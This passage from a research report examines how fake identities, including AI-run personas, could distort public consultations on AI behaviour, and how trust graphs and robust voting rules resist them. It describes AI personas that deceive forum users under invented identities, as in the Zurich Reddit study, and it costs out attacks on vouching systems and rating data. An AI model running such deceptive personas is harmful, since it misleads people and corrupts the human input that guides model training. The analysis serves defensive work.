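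The older graph methods did worse. Breuer and colleagues compared them on a Facebook network of about a million users in one country. SybilBelief, the best of them, reached 77% at most, and it was no better than guessing for newcomers who had sent more than 45 friend requests. SybilRank tended to rank the busiest fakes as more trustworthy than real users with few friends. These fakes had befriended people who accept nearly everyone, and the graph methods counted those friendships as evidence that the fakes were real.

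SybilEdge's results are limited by the test, which used past data and labels from Facebook's own classifiers. Its score therefore partly measures how well it agrees with those classifiers. SybilEdge also needs records of refused friend requests and reliable labels for many existing users, which few organisations have. It does tolerate some wrong labels, and still scored above 80% for newcomers who had sent more than 20 requests when the researchers deliberately reversed 30% of the labels.

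### Attackers who adapt

Spammers created most of the fake accounts on Renren and Tuenti, and they had little reason to study social-graph defences. In *Thank You For Being A Friend*, Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows how these defences work. They tested Íntegro, SybilFrame and VoteTrust. VoteTrust counts each refused friend request as a vote against the sender and gives more weight to votes from trusted accounts.

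People are more likely to accept a friend request from a stranger if they have friends in common. Based on earlier research, Koll and colleagues assumed that a fake account's success rate would rise from 20% with no mutual friends to 70% with many. Their simulated attacker therefore concentrated on the friends of people who had already accepted a fake. Each acceptance made others more likely, which reduced the refusals that defences use as a warning sign.

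This weakened all three defences on a Facebook network of 4,039 accounts. Íntegro and SybilFrame gave fakes and real people largely overlapping ranks. VoteTrust performed best, ranking a random real account above a random fake more than 80% of the time. But to remove every fake, it would also have had to exclude about 30% of real users. With success rates of 10% to 50%, it would still have had to exclude about 10% of them.

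The simulation may have understated how well Íntegro and SybilFrame work. Koll and colleagues did not have the data to train the two systems' classifiers, so they reproduced the error rates reported in the original papers. SybilFrame's classifier missed 80% of attack edges. In a further test, SybilFrame performed well against the attack if its classifier missed no more than 30%.

Attackers can also exploit changes in accounts and friendships over time, because most proofs cover a network only at a single moment. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses*, by Liu, Gao and colleagues, describes an attacker who stays within the permitted number of Sybils but keeps replacing them. Suppose a defence allows 100 Sybils at a time, and a voting system checks people's identities only when they vote. An attacker who replaces all 100 nine times during the voting period can cast 1,000 votes without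 ever exceeding the limit.

Attack edges can also change over time. Liu and colleagues model an attacker who spends R dollars a week and pays E dollars a week to maintain each friendship. The attacker can keep only R/E attack edges at once, but can let old ones lapse and make new ones closer to the trust seeds. This can eventually let the Sybils escape detection by SybilRank.

SybilLimit has a more serious weakness, because attackers can use replacement identities to disable the counters that limit how many newcomers each route admits. There is then no limit on the number of Sybils. With SumUp, attackers can use changes over time to block honest people's votes. Attackers need patience for both methods, and the evidence comes from analysis and simulation rather than attacks on live networks. An organiser could prevent some of the damage by fixing the list of participants before voting starts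 and changing the seeds often.

### Which conditions separated success from failure?

The defences' success depended more on how many real friends the fakes had made than on the choice of algorithm. Among the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest at Tuenti in 2011, 80% had no more than ten friends. This pattern is partly circular, because SybilRank gives low ranks to accounts with weak connections to real people. But it also shows that Tuenti had many low-effort, poorly connected fakes for SybilRank to find.

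Tuenti's invitation-only rule may have helped, because every fake started with a link to whoever had invited it. Cao and colleagues found fewer than 70,000 isolated accounts, and many of the fakes they caught were linked to one another in large clusters. Anyone could join Renren, and a fake there could approach real people without ever linking to another fake. Requiring invitations is a weak barrier, since one fake can invite the next, but it creates links that a graph method can use.

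Success also depended on having people to check the results. SybilRank's list saved Tuenti's inspectors a great deal of time, even in the part where half the accounts were real. If Tuenti had suspended those accounts automatically, it would have removed one real user for every fake.

When fake accounts had many real users as friends, the methods that worked used more data than the friendship graph. Íntegro needed examples of users who had accepted or refused friend requests from fakes, and SybilEdge needed millions of labelled accounts and a record of every friend request. Graph neural networks, which learn how to combine an account's own traits with those of its neighbours, typically need labelled examples too. Social networks collect this information as part of their business, but the organiser of a single public consultation doesn't have it at the start.

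New accounts are a problem for every method except SybilEdge. In 2014, Boshmaf and colleagues left out anyone who had joined Tuenti in the previous 30 days, because 93% of these newcomers had 46 friends or fewer and would probably have ranked among the fakes. The team checked 100 of the excluded accounts by hand and found six fakes, one of which had already befriended 103 real people.

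## Would a trust graph protect an AI consultation from AI-run personas?

A trust graph would probably not protect most AI consultations on its own. Participants seldom know one another, so the organiser has no graph to use. The organiser could use the graph of a large social network instead, but fake personas can easily join those networks. Communities whose members vouch for people they have met are harder to enter, but they are small, and an attacker can still buy or rent a member's account.

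### Participants are usually strangers

An organiser who wants a representative sample picks people at random, which almost guarantees that they do not know one another. Suppose each American adult has stable relationships with 150 others, a common estimate of how many a person can maintain. If an organiser picks 1,000 people from about 260 million adults, the expected number of links in the whole sample is

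(1,000 × 999 / 2) × (150 / 260,000,000) ≈ 0.3

Such a sample would probably not include any pairs of friends. Anthropic recruited about this many Americans for its public constitution, and OpenAI recruited a similar number of people across 19 countries. Members of survey panels sometimes recruit friends, so a real sample might include a few friendships, but social-graph defences need several per person.

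Asking participants to invite people they know would create links, but it would also fill the sample with the friends of whoever joined first. To use a graph with a random sample, the organiser needs a large existing network that includes most of the people who might take part.

### Borrowing a social network

Social media platforms are the obvious source of a trust graph. Participants could log in with an existing account, and the platform could tell the organiser how well connected that account is to trusted users. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven projects that try to prove people are unique without a central authority. They doubted that large social networks could do this for civic decisions, because fake accounts can easily form real relationships there, as they did on Renren and Twitter, and because people would depend on a private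 company for their identity. An AI developer may not mind that dependence, but participants might, especially if the same company ran the network and trained the model.

Financial records form another kind of graph, in which payments link accounts. These links tend to expose fakes because one owner often funds them all. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, point out that this evidence weakens when the owner sends money through an exchange or another intermediary. They look instead for accounts with similar habits, but their method needs at least ten transactions per account. A participant who answers one set of questions in a consultation leaves no such history.

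### Building a network by vouching

An organiser could instead use a network that people join in order to prove they are unique. BrightID is one example. BrightID's *Universal Proof of Uniqueness* (2020) describes how it works:

1. Two people connect when one scans a code on the other's phone and both confirm. Each sees when the other joined and how many connections they have.
2. Both sign the connection cryptographically, and independent computers add it to their copies of the graph.
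3. Software compares each user's group of close contacts with trusted "seed groups", using methods partly based on SybilRank.
4. An application learns that a user has passed and has only one verified identity there. It does not learn which BrightID account the user holds.

Unlike Tuenti, BrightID cannot rely on staff to inspect suspicious accounts, so it needs an automatic cut-off. It proposes adding simulated fake accounts to the graph and setting the cut-off according to how they rank. How well this works depends on how closely the simulation matches a real attacker, who may behave differently.

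BrightID's users have included people with a reason to cheat. According to Optimism's *BrightID*, a project profile, it was the first verification method used by Gitcoin Grants, which distributes money to software projects partly according to how many people support them. But Gitcoin's *How do you prevent Sybil attacks?* lists BrightID alongside text-message checks, old GitHub accounts and some undisclosed signals. At the time, Gitcoin acted only against the most egregious attacks and was quietly collecting data on the rest, so we can't tell from its use of BrightID how many fakes BrightID kept out. In September 2020, BrightID had 556 users with a positive score, and Siddarth and colleagues considered its algorithm unproven.

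Outsiders can test the network of Ğ1, a cryptocurrency used mainly in France and nearby countries, because enough of it has been published. Ğ1 pays each member a regular income, so an extra identity is worth money. Five members must vouch for a newcomer, and each member can vouch for at most 100 people. The newcomer must also be within five steps of at least 80% of the network's well-connected members.

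Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculated that five dishonest members could add about 20 billion fakes in the worst case, because each fake can vouch for more fakes. That would require every well-connected member to have vouched for all five attackers, so Isenmann also simulated a simple attack on the real network of April 2020, which had 2,590 members. The simulations started from 100,000 random groups of five members.

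Most groups could add about 100 fakes, or just under 4% of the enlarged membership, but a few could add about 1,500, or 37%. The distance rule made it hard to add more, because fakes admitted by other fakes were too far from the well-connected honest members.

A more efficient attack could exceed these numbers, since Isenmann chose an inefficient one that was easy to calculate. The simulation also left out a rule that makes members wait five days between vouches. If the five attackers vouched for every fake themselves, adding 100 would take about 500 days. That delay would stop someone who heard about a consultation last week, but an attacker could get around it by starting years ahead.

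Attackers can also damage a vouching system without getting any fake members in. At HumanityDAO, members voted on whether applicants were real, partly by looking at their social media profiles. The project attracted about 640 members before growth stalled. In one of several attacks, someone made joining prohibitively expensive by changing the software. HumanityDAO closed in January 2020.

In 2020, Siddarth and colleagues found no evidence that vouching networks could resist attackers who combined several methods. Later work on Ğ1 gives a better idea of how much damage a small group could do, but it is still a simulation.

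### Communities that limit the share of fakes

Poupko, Shapiro, Talmon and colleagues assumed that a few Sybils (fake identities) will get in, and asked how a community could keep growing without letting the Sybils' share rise. *Sybil-Resilient Conductance-Based Community Expansion* (Poupko, Shahaf and colleagues, 2019) proposed admitting newcomers only while the graph of trust between members stays well connected.

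A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Conductance is low when a group has few links to the rest of the graph. Suppose the community keeps its conductance at or above Φ, each Sybil has at least d links, and the Sybils together have less than half of all the links. With g attack edges, the definition of conductance then gives

number of Sybils ≤ g / (Φ × d)

If Φ is 0.2 and each Sybil has ten links, 20 attack edges allow at most ten Sybils. At the rate in SybilLimit's simulations, the same 20 edges would allow about 200.

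The limit of ten Sybils assumes a conductance of 0.2. The Facebook network that Alvisi and colleagues studied had a conductance of about 0.02, which would raise the limit to 100. To keep its conductance at 0.2, a community with ordinary circles of friends would have to turn away many honest newcomers or ask them to form links outside their own circle. Either measure would be hardest on the minorities that social-graph defences already tend to exclude.

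The group has built on this idea in other papers. *Genuine Personal Identifiers and Mutual Sureties for Sybil-Resilient Community Growth* shows that a community whose members vouch for one another's identities can grow indefinitely while the share of Sybils stays bounded. In *Sybil-Resilient Coin Minting*, Poupko, Shapiro and Talmon (2020) designed a currency on the assumption that some Sybils would remain. These results are mathematical and still assume that honest people form few links with fakes, which language models could make less likely.

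### What AI does to the price of an attack edge

If an attacker spends a on each attempt to form a link and a share p of attempts succeed, each attack edge costs

a / p

Real people on Renren accepted 26% of the fakes' friend requests. On a network like that, fakes could easily form attack edges even before language models, because they didn't have to hold a conversation. AI makes more difference on networks where people accept requests only from those they have got to know.

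The prices below are invented to show how much an attacker's costs depend on the kind of link. They assume that each conversation costs $7.50 in working time if a person holds it and 10 cents if a language model does, and that a quarter of strangers then accept an online link. For a vouch in person, they assume that the attacker also spends $50 on each meeting and that half of the people they meet agree to vouch.

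| Type of link | Cost per link if a person writes | Cost per link if a model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Online link after a conversation | $30 | $0.40 |
| Vouch after a meeting | $115 | $100 |

AI cuts the price of the online link by almost 99% but the price of the vouch by only 13%, because someone still has to turn up. AI could also raise p if personas make a better impression than the people who used to run fake accounts.

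### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI personas could persuade strangers on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its early results, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

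The team compared three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised, using the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits as guessed from past posts | 18% |
| Based only on the post | 17% |
| Written by a model trained on successful comments from the forum | 9% |
| Ordinary human comments, for comparison | 3% |

The results cover only 478 posts because the team left out posts that were later deleted, which may have affected the percentages. The human average also includes many hurried comments. Even so, the personalised replies did better than about 99% of the forum's regular commenters. Guessing the poster's traits seems to have added little, since the generic replies did almost as well.

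The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. The researchers wrote that no user had suggested that AI might be writing the comments. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reported that Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts the team later disclosed, although the order of events is unclear. The remaining 13 would be enough for an attacker who can replace lost accounts cheaply.

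The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules banned AI-written comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules, but said the subject was important enough to justify breaking them and that telling users would have made the study unworkable.

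Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University argued it had harmed the forum itself, because people there could no longer trust that they were talking to a person. The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The commission said the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings.

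Reddit then banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university later said the researchers would not publish their results and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

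The critics had a good case, partly because the study could have been designed differently. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. A test of whether AI personas can obtain vouches would have to deceive people for longer, but a vouching community could agree to the test in advance. BrightID's supporters planned something similar in 2020, when a charity was going to pay each verified user $1 a month, partly to tempt attackers into revealing the system's weaknesses.

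### From winning an argument to getting a vouch

The Reddit experiment is good evidence that AI personas can persuade strangers and build a reputation, but much weaker evidence about trust graphs. Its subjects had asked strangers to persuade them, and they risked nothing by awarding a delta. Nobody had to befriend the persona, remember it a month later or confirm that it was a real person.

Getting someone to follow an account or accept a friend request is often easier than changing their mind, and AI may remove some of the remaining obstacles. In 2016, people ran Russia's fake Twitter accounts by hand, and 1% of users saw 70% of what those accounts posted. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could overcome the limits on cost and speed that such operations faced.

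"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Such a swarm could map a social network, find the communities most open to it and win followers with messages tailored to each community. It could also stay in a community for months or years.

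If swarms worked this way, their agents could look for people who accept almost anyone, which would make attack edges easier to create. They could also approach people close to a trust seed, where each attack edge does the most damage. Because the agents' posts and schedules would vary, staff would have more trouble finding them by looking for accounts that behave alike.

Schroeder and colleagues say that much of this is a forecast. They also mention an opposing trend, that people are becoming more sceptical of content they cannot verify. If people respond to AI by refusing to link with strangers, attack edges will become harder to create, but honest newcomers will also find it harder to join.

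In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) judged that the components of swarms were already emerging but that nobody had yet shown that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use. It distinguishes swarms from groups of AI personas that human operators still largely direct. The distinction matters little for a small consultation, because one person with a language model could probably direct 200 personas.

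A vouch requires more of the person giving it, but how much more depends on the rules. Members of Ğ1 promise to vouch only for people they have met or know well enough to reach in several ways, such as by phone, email and video call. BrightID held weekly online meetings where newcomers could meet members and form links. In both systems, an honest member could vouch for someone they had never met in person.

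A persona that remembers every conversation and stays friendly for six months might meet that standard. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often one would succeed. The Reddit results make success plausible, especially since the team used 2024 models and today's are much stronger. An organiser should therefore not treat a vouch based on online acquaintance as much safer than an accepted friend request.

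If members vouch only for people they have met face to face, an AI-run persona needs a human accomplice to get a vouch. An AI system can find suitable people, arrange the meeting and write the messages before and after it, but the accomplice has to attend.

### What a few attack edges can do

A small number of attack edges can matter a great deal when few people take part. In SybilLimit's simulations, each attack edge let in about ten Sybils. At that rate, a network with a million honest accounts and 1,000 attack edges would let in about 10,000 Sybils. They would make up only about 1% of accepted accounts, but they could be a much larger share of a consultation's participants if they all took part and most honest users didn't.

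But a consultation counts only those who take part. An attacker can make every Sybil vote, while most honest people ignore the invitation. If a share t of the honest accounts take part, the Sybils' share of participants is

10,000 / (10,000 + t × 1,000,000)

| Honest turnout | Honest participants | Sybils' share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50% |
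| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |

At 1% turnout, Sybils make up half of participants, even though the defence performs as it did in the simulations. A thousand attack edges is also a small number for a network this size. Seven fakes would exceed it if each had as many attack edges as the typical fake in Renren's largest cluster.

An organiser could reduce the damage by limiting votes instead of accounts. With SumUp, 1,000 attack edges would usually deliver about 1,000 fake votes. At 1% turnout, that would be 9% of the total instead of half.

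A small community would be vulnerable even if every honest member voted. With 1,000 honest participants, 20 attack edges would let in about 200 Sybils, or 17% of all accepted accounts. Their votes could turn a 600 to 400 lead into a tie.

The rate of ten Sybils per attack edge comes mainly from simulations of networks with about a million accounts, so these examples are illustrations, not forecasts. The rate was sometimes higher in very small networks, so 200 may be too low for a community of 1,000.

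### Would in-person ties keep fakes out?

Supporters of trust graphs can reply that the graph should count only ties between people who have met. AI does little to make such ties easier to obtain, so the attack remains difficult. This is the best argument for using a trust graph against AI personas, and it is partly right. An attacker who needs 1,000 in-person vouches would have to organise a large and conspicuous campaign.

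Attacking a small community costs less. At the invented price of $100 each, 20 in-person vouches cost $2,000. If each vouch lets in ten Sybils, the attacker pays $10 per Sybil. The $2,000 would deter someone who only wants to cause trouble, but a company that cared about how a widely used model describes its products could easily afford it.

Meeting in person also doesn't stop someone from creating several identities, even without AI. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses an earlier system in which people met at "keysigning parties" to confirm that a digital key belonged to the person who presented it. Someone could attend several parties with different guests and collect signatures under a different name at each. The signers would all have met a real person, but none would know about the other names. The paper concludes that "social trust solves the wrong problem",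 because it can show that someone exists without showing that they have only one identity.

A vouching community would therefore also need a way to check that nobody enrols twice, which personhood credentials try to provide. Without such a check, an attacker does best in a network of many small groups that rarely meet, and a network that grows through local gatherings is likely to have that structure.

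#### Bought and rented accounts

An attacker can avoid the meetings by paying a member for their account. In SybilLimit's model, the account then becomes a Sybil and all its links to honest people become attack edges. If a member with 20 in-person contacts sells their account, the buyer gets all 20 attack edges from the example above in one purchase. Yu and colleagues in effect simulated this by turning randomly chosen accounts into Sybils to create attack edges.

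People already sell access to their survey accounts, so they could plausibly sell access to vouched accounts too. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that attackers can hijack verified accounts.

BrightID's defence against bribery is to let members take back accounts they have sold. Users name at least three trusted contacts, and any two of them can help a user replace the key that controls the account. A member could accept a bribe, hand over the key and then replace it, which makes an account a poor long-term investment for the buyer. This offers less protection to a consultation that lasts a week, because the buyer needs the account only until the vote closes, and it offers none if the seller is happy to cooperate.

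Penalties for careless vouching can help too. BrightID users stake reputation points on each connection and lose them if the other person is never verified. In Proof of Humanity, a system that the dispute-resolution service Kleros was planning in 2020, members would deposit money when they vouched for someone, and would lose both the deposit and their own place on the register if that person was fake. But penalties work only if someone later discovers the fake, and a well-made persona may never be caught. Penalties also give honest members a reason not to vouch for real people they don't know well, such as newcomers.

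#### Too few members

The other problem with in-person networks is that hardly anyone belongs to one. Ğ1 had 2,801 members in September 2020, seven years after the project behind it began. Siddarth and colleagues observed that such networks grow at a "human rate", because each new member must meet several existing ones. Ğ1's rules are designed to slow growth, which helps keep fakes out.

The people who join a trust graph are also unlikely to represent the public. Members of a French alternative currency probably share some views about money and technology. If an AI developer accepted only people with five vouches, it would hear from a few thousand enthusiasts. If it also accepted people without vouches, an attacker would send the fakes in without vouches. The developer could give vouched participants more weight, but then the enthusiasts would count for more than everyone else.

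Joining also puts members' privacy at risk. BrightID does not publish names, but its graph of connections is public. Siddarth and colleagues warned that outsiders who identified some members might be able to work out who others were. People who want to criticise their government or employer in a consultation may reasonably prefer not to appear in such a graph.

#### Where a trust graph could help

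A trust graph makes more sense for a community whose members already meet. Suppose a nurses' union wants to write rules for how a medical chatbot should talk to patients. Its members work together, so many could vouch for one another without a special trip. Each workplace could provide a trust seed, and staff could contact people with few links before refusing them. Coverage would be good because the union wants to hear only from nurses.

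The union would still need to watch for sold accounts and members enrolled twice. Its membership list might keep out more fakes than the graph would. The graph would be most useful for finding names on the list that nobody seems to know.

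## Can the counting rule limit fake participants who get in?

A counting rule can limit what fake participants achieve, but usually only while they are a minority, and the protection also disadvantages honest participants. SumUp uses a social graph to limit votes. The rules below use only the votes or ratings, so an organiser can also apply them to strangers.

### Rules that make extra votes useless

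A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by voting more than once. Majority rule fails this test, because a second vote can break a tie. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules pass it, among those that treat all options alike and never give anyone a reason to stay away. They all have the same form:

1. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random and ignores the votes.
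2. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If not, a coin flip decides.

With two options, the best such rule is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise flip a coin, even if the vote is 100 to 1. In that case, the lone dissenter could force a tie by adding 99 false names, and a rule that treats both options alike has to give each side an even chance in a tie. To remove the incentive to add false names, the rule must give the dissenter that even chance from the start.

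Such a rule would be useless for a consultation. In OpenAI's survey, about 1,000 people ranked four candidate answers to each prompt. Unless every participant agreed on the order of at least one pair of answers, each answer would have a 25% chance of winning.

### If each extra identity costs something

Extra identities are rarely free, and even a small cost makes better rules possible. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, studied a choice between two options where everyone's first vote is free and each further vote costs c. They measured c as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. The best false-name-proof rule still follows a unanimous vote. Otherwise, it gives the leading option a probability of winning of

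1/2 + c × (size of the lead)

up to a maximum of 1. One more vote then raises a side's chance by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by two votes wins 80% of the time, and one that leads by four always wins.

The rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c). In a large electorate, the lead is nearly always larger, and Wagman and Conitzer proved that the chance of choosing the majority's option approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Their *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (2014) extends the approach to arbitrary identity costs.

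However, the organiser has to set c for the participant with the most to gain. Suppose an extra account costs $10. If nobody values the result at more than $1,000, c is 0.01 and a lead of 50 votes guarantees a win. If a company values it at $1 million, c is 0.00001 and a guaranteed win takes a lead of 50,000 votes. A vote of 600 to 400 would then give the majority only a 50.2% chance of winning.

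People on the same side can also share the cost of extra votes. The best rule that resists such groups is much less responsive to voters' preferences. With c at 0.1, a vote of 600 to 400 gives the majority a 54% chance of winning, whereas the rule for individuals guarantees it a win. If between a third and two thirds of voters prefer one option, the group rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows.

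### Requiring more than a majority for change

These rules treat all options alike. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon's *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* avoids the impossibility result by favouring the status quo. It accepts that some Sybils will vote, and sets the support needed for a change high enough that they cannot force one through against an honest majority.

Let σ be the Sybils' share of all votes. In the worst case, every Sybil supports the proposal. It then has majority support among honest voters only if the total is more than

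σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2

If 100 of 1,000 votes come from Sybils, the threshold is 550. If all the Sybils vote yes, a proposal still needs more than 450 of the 900 honest votes to pass.

Honest voters pay for this when the Sybils vote no. More than 550 of the 900 must then support the change, which is 61%. The general formula for the honest support needed is

1/2 + σ/(1 − σ)

| Sybils' share of votes | Share of all votes needed | Share of honest votes needed if every Sybil votes no |
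|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

A proposal passes only if its support exceeds the share shown, so once a third of the votes come from Sybils, they can block a change that every honest voter wants. The rule can also block honest majorities when there are no Sybils. If the organiser allows for 10% Sybils but there are none, a proposal with 54% support fails.

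The organiser has to estimate σ, and the rule is unsafe if the estimate is too low. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles. Convincing fake personas would pass many such checks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 voters are Sybils but the check finds only half of them, so the organiser sets the threshold at 55%. The Sybils and 351 of the 800 honest voters could then pass a proposal that the other 56% of honest voters oppose.

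Low turnout causes a further problem, because Sybils all vote and many honest people don't. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, counted honest people who stay away as part of the electorate. If μ is their share of it and σ is now the Sybils' share of the whole electorate, a rule can protect the honest majority and still allow change only if

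3σ + 2μ < 1

They proved that no rule does better when absent voters may hold any opinion. Even without Sybils, more than half the electorate has to vote. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

The condition is much easier to meet if the honest people who vote are a random sample of all honest people. It becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means Sybils must cast less than a third of the votes. But the people who answer an open consultation are seldom a random sample, since those with strong views have more reason to respond.

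The rule needs a status quo, so it can be used in a consultation on changing an existing rulebook, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but not in a comparison between two new chatbot answers. It favours whoever wrote the current text, which is usually the developer. It also helps an attacker who likes the current text, because blocking a change takes fewer fake participants than forcing one through.

### Caps, medians and trimming

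In a ratings dataset, an organiser can limit how much each account contributes. If 1,000 honest raters submit ten ratings each and 100 fakes submit 200 each, the fakes supply two thirds of the data. A cap of ten ratings per account cuts their share to 9%, and the attacker would need 2,000 accounts to get back to two thirds. The cap also discards ratings from honest enthusiasts, who may provide most of the data in a language with few raters.

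Medians and trimming limit the effect of extreme answers. Suppose 12 honest people rate a criterion 2 out of 10 and four fakes rate it 10. The average rises from 2 to 4, but the median stays at 2. Trimming the top and bottom quarter of the ratings before averaging also gives 2.

Fakes can still move a median, but only by a limited amount. If k fakes all give the highest possible rating and H honest people take part, the median moves from the middle of the honest ratings to a point

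k / (2H)

further up the order. With 1,000 honest people and 111 fakes, it moves from the 50th percentile of honest opinion to about the 56th. That is a small change if opinions are spread evenly along the scale, but a large one if they form two distant camps of nearly equal size.

Shahaf and colleagues combine a median with the status quo. If the median is above the current value, their rule discards as many of the highest votes as there could be fake participants, then takes the median again. The value rises to the new median only if that is still above the current value. Suppose the current value is 5, and 11 people, of whom up to two may be fake, vote 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 10. The median is 7. Without the two highest votes it is 6, so the value rises to 6. The same method works in reverse for reductions.

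None of this helps when people choose between two answers, the usual form of preference data. The median of a set of yes and no votes is whichever answer has the majority. Trimming the same number of votes from each side leaves the winner unchanged, so 21 fake participants can still overturn a vote of 510 to 490.

### Training methods that discourage lying

A developer could apply a median to people's underlying preferences instead of their separate choices. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues designed such a method in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) to deal with raters who lie about their preferences to steer a model. A method is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting what they want.

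One of their examples shows how a rater can gain from lying. Suppose two people judge answers on brevity and politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness. If both are truthful, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike politeness, A's total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins.

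Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. They also proved that any method that fully protects against strategic raters (a "strategyproof" method) can, in the worst case, provide only 1/k of the best achievable benefit, where k is the number of raters. For 1,000 raters, that is 0.1%.

Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results:

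1. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each quality of an answer, it finds the median weight that raters give it, allowing for those margins.
3. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of the possible medians.

The most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Halving that gain therefore takes four times as many comparisons per rater. Participants in OpenAI's survey ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which gives only 30 to 120 comparisons per participant. The proof also assumes that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the model can produce any combination of them.

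The guarantee covers a fixed set of raters who may lie, but not a rater who joins again under other names. A rater gains little by exaggerating under a median, but adding 111 fakes to 1,000 honest raters can move the median of every quality at once. In the theory, the method also gets closer to the best result as more raters join, but only if they are different people.

### How much influence does one rater have?

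Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that when people disagree, ordinary training on pooled ratings affects their welfare, on average, exactly as if the system drew one rater at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. The result again assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of an answer's features, and also that training covers the same mix of questions the finished model will face.

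A group's influence on a question is therefore its share of the ratings on that question. Fake participants who supply 10% of the ratings get their way about 10% of the time. If 20 fakes and five honest people rate a rare topic, the fakes get their way 80% of the time.

Random dictatorship is the rule of drawing a person at random and doing what they want. It is strategyproof, since lying can only make the outcome worse for the person drawn. But it is not false-name-proof, because each fake name an attacker adds raises their chance of being drawn. One person among 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of deciding, while an attacker who adds 111 fakes to 1,000 honest people has about a 10% chance.

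Random dictatorship is less sensitive than majority rule to a few fake participants in a close vote. If 510 of 1,000 people prefer an answer, adding 20 fakes who oppose it removes its majority but lowers its chance under random dictatorship only from 51% to 50%. The disadvantage appears in lopsided votes. If 95% of people want a chatbot to refuse a request, it would still comply 5% of the time. In the worst case, people with weak preferences outnumber a few who would suffer badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss of welfare relative to the best result then has no upper limit, but they did not find such an extreme pattern in the four real datasets they examined.

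They also show how a developer could adjust people's influence directly. One option guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. Another reduces the weight of anyone whose participation harms others too much.

Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test either option against fake personas, and both look open to abuse. A fake persona could report extreme preferences so that it appears to need protection. In their data from 2,387 people who had judged chatbot answers, a small number who needed protection accounted for the loss to everyone else, so even a few fakes might matter. The limit on harm applies to each participant separately, so 100 fakes could each stay below it while doing a lot of harm together. When the method calculates the harm one fake does to "everyone else", it includes the other 99 fakes in that group.

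### Duplicate answers and duplicate voters

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the effect of clones in a dataset, meaning nearly identical answers rather than Sybils. Standard training ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, so adding a copy of one answer can change the order of two others.

Suppose people compare answers A, B and C. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 57.5%, so A comes first. If someone adds a near-copy of C, A's average stays at 60%, but B's rises to 63.3% because B now has two opponents that it beats 75% of the time, so B comes first although nobody has changed their mind.

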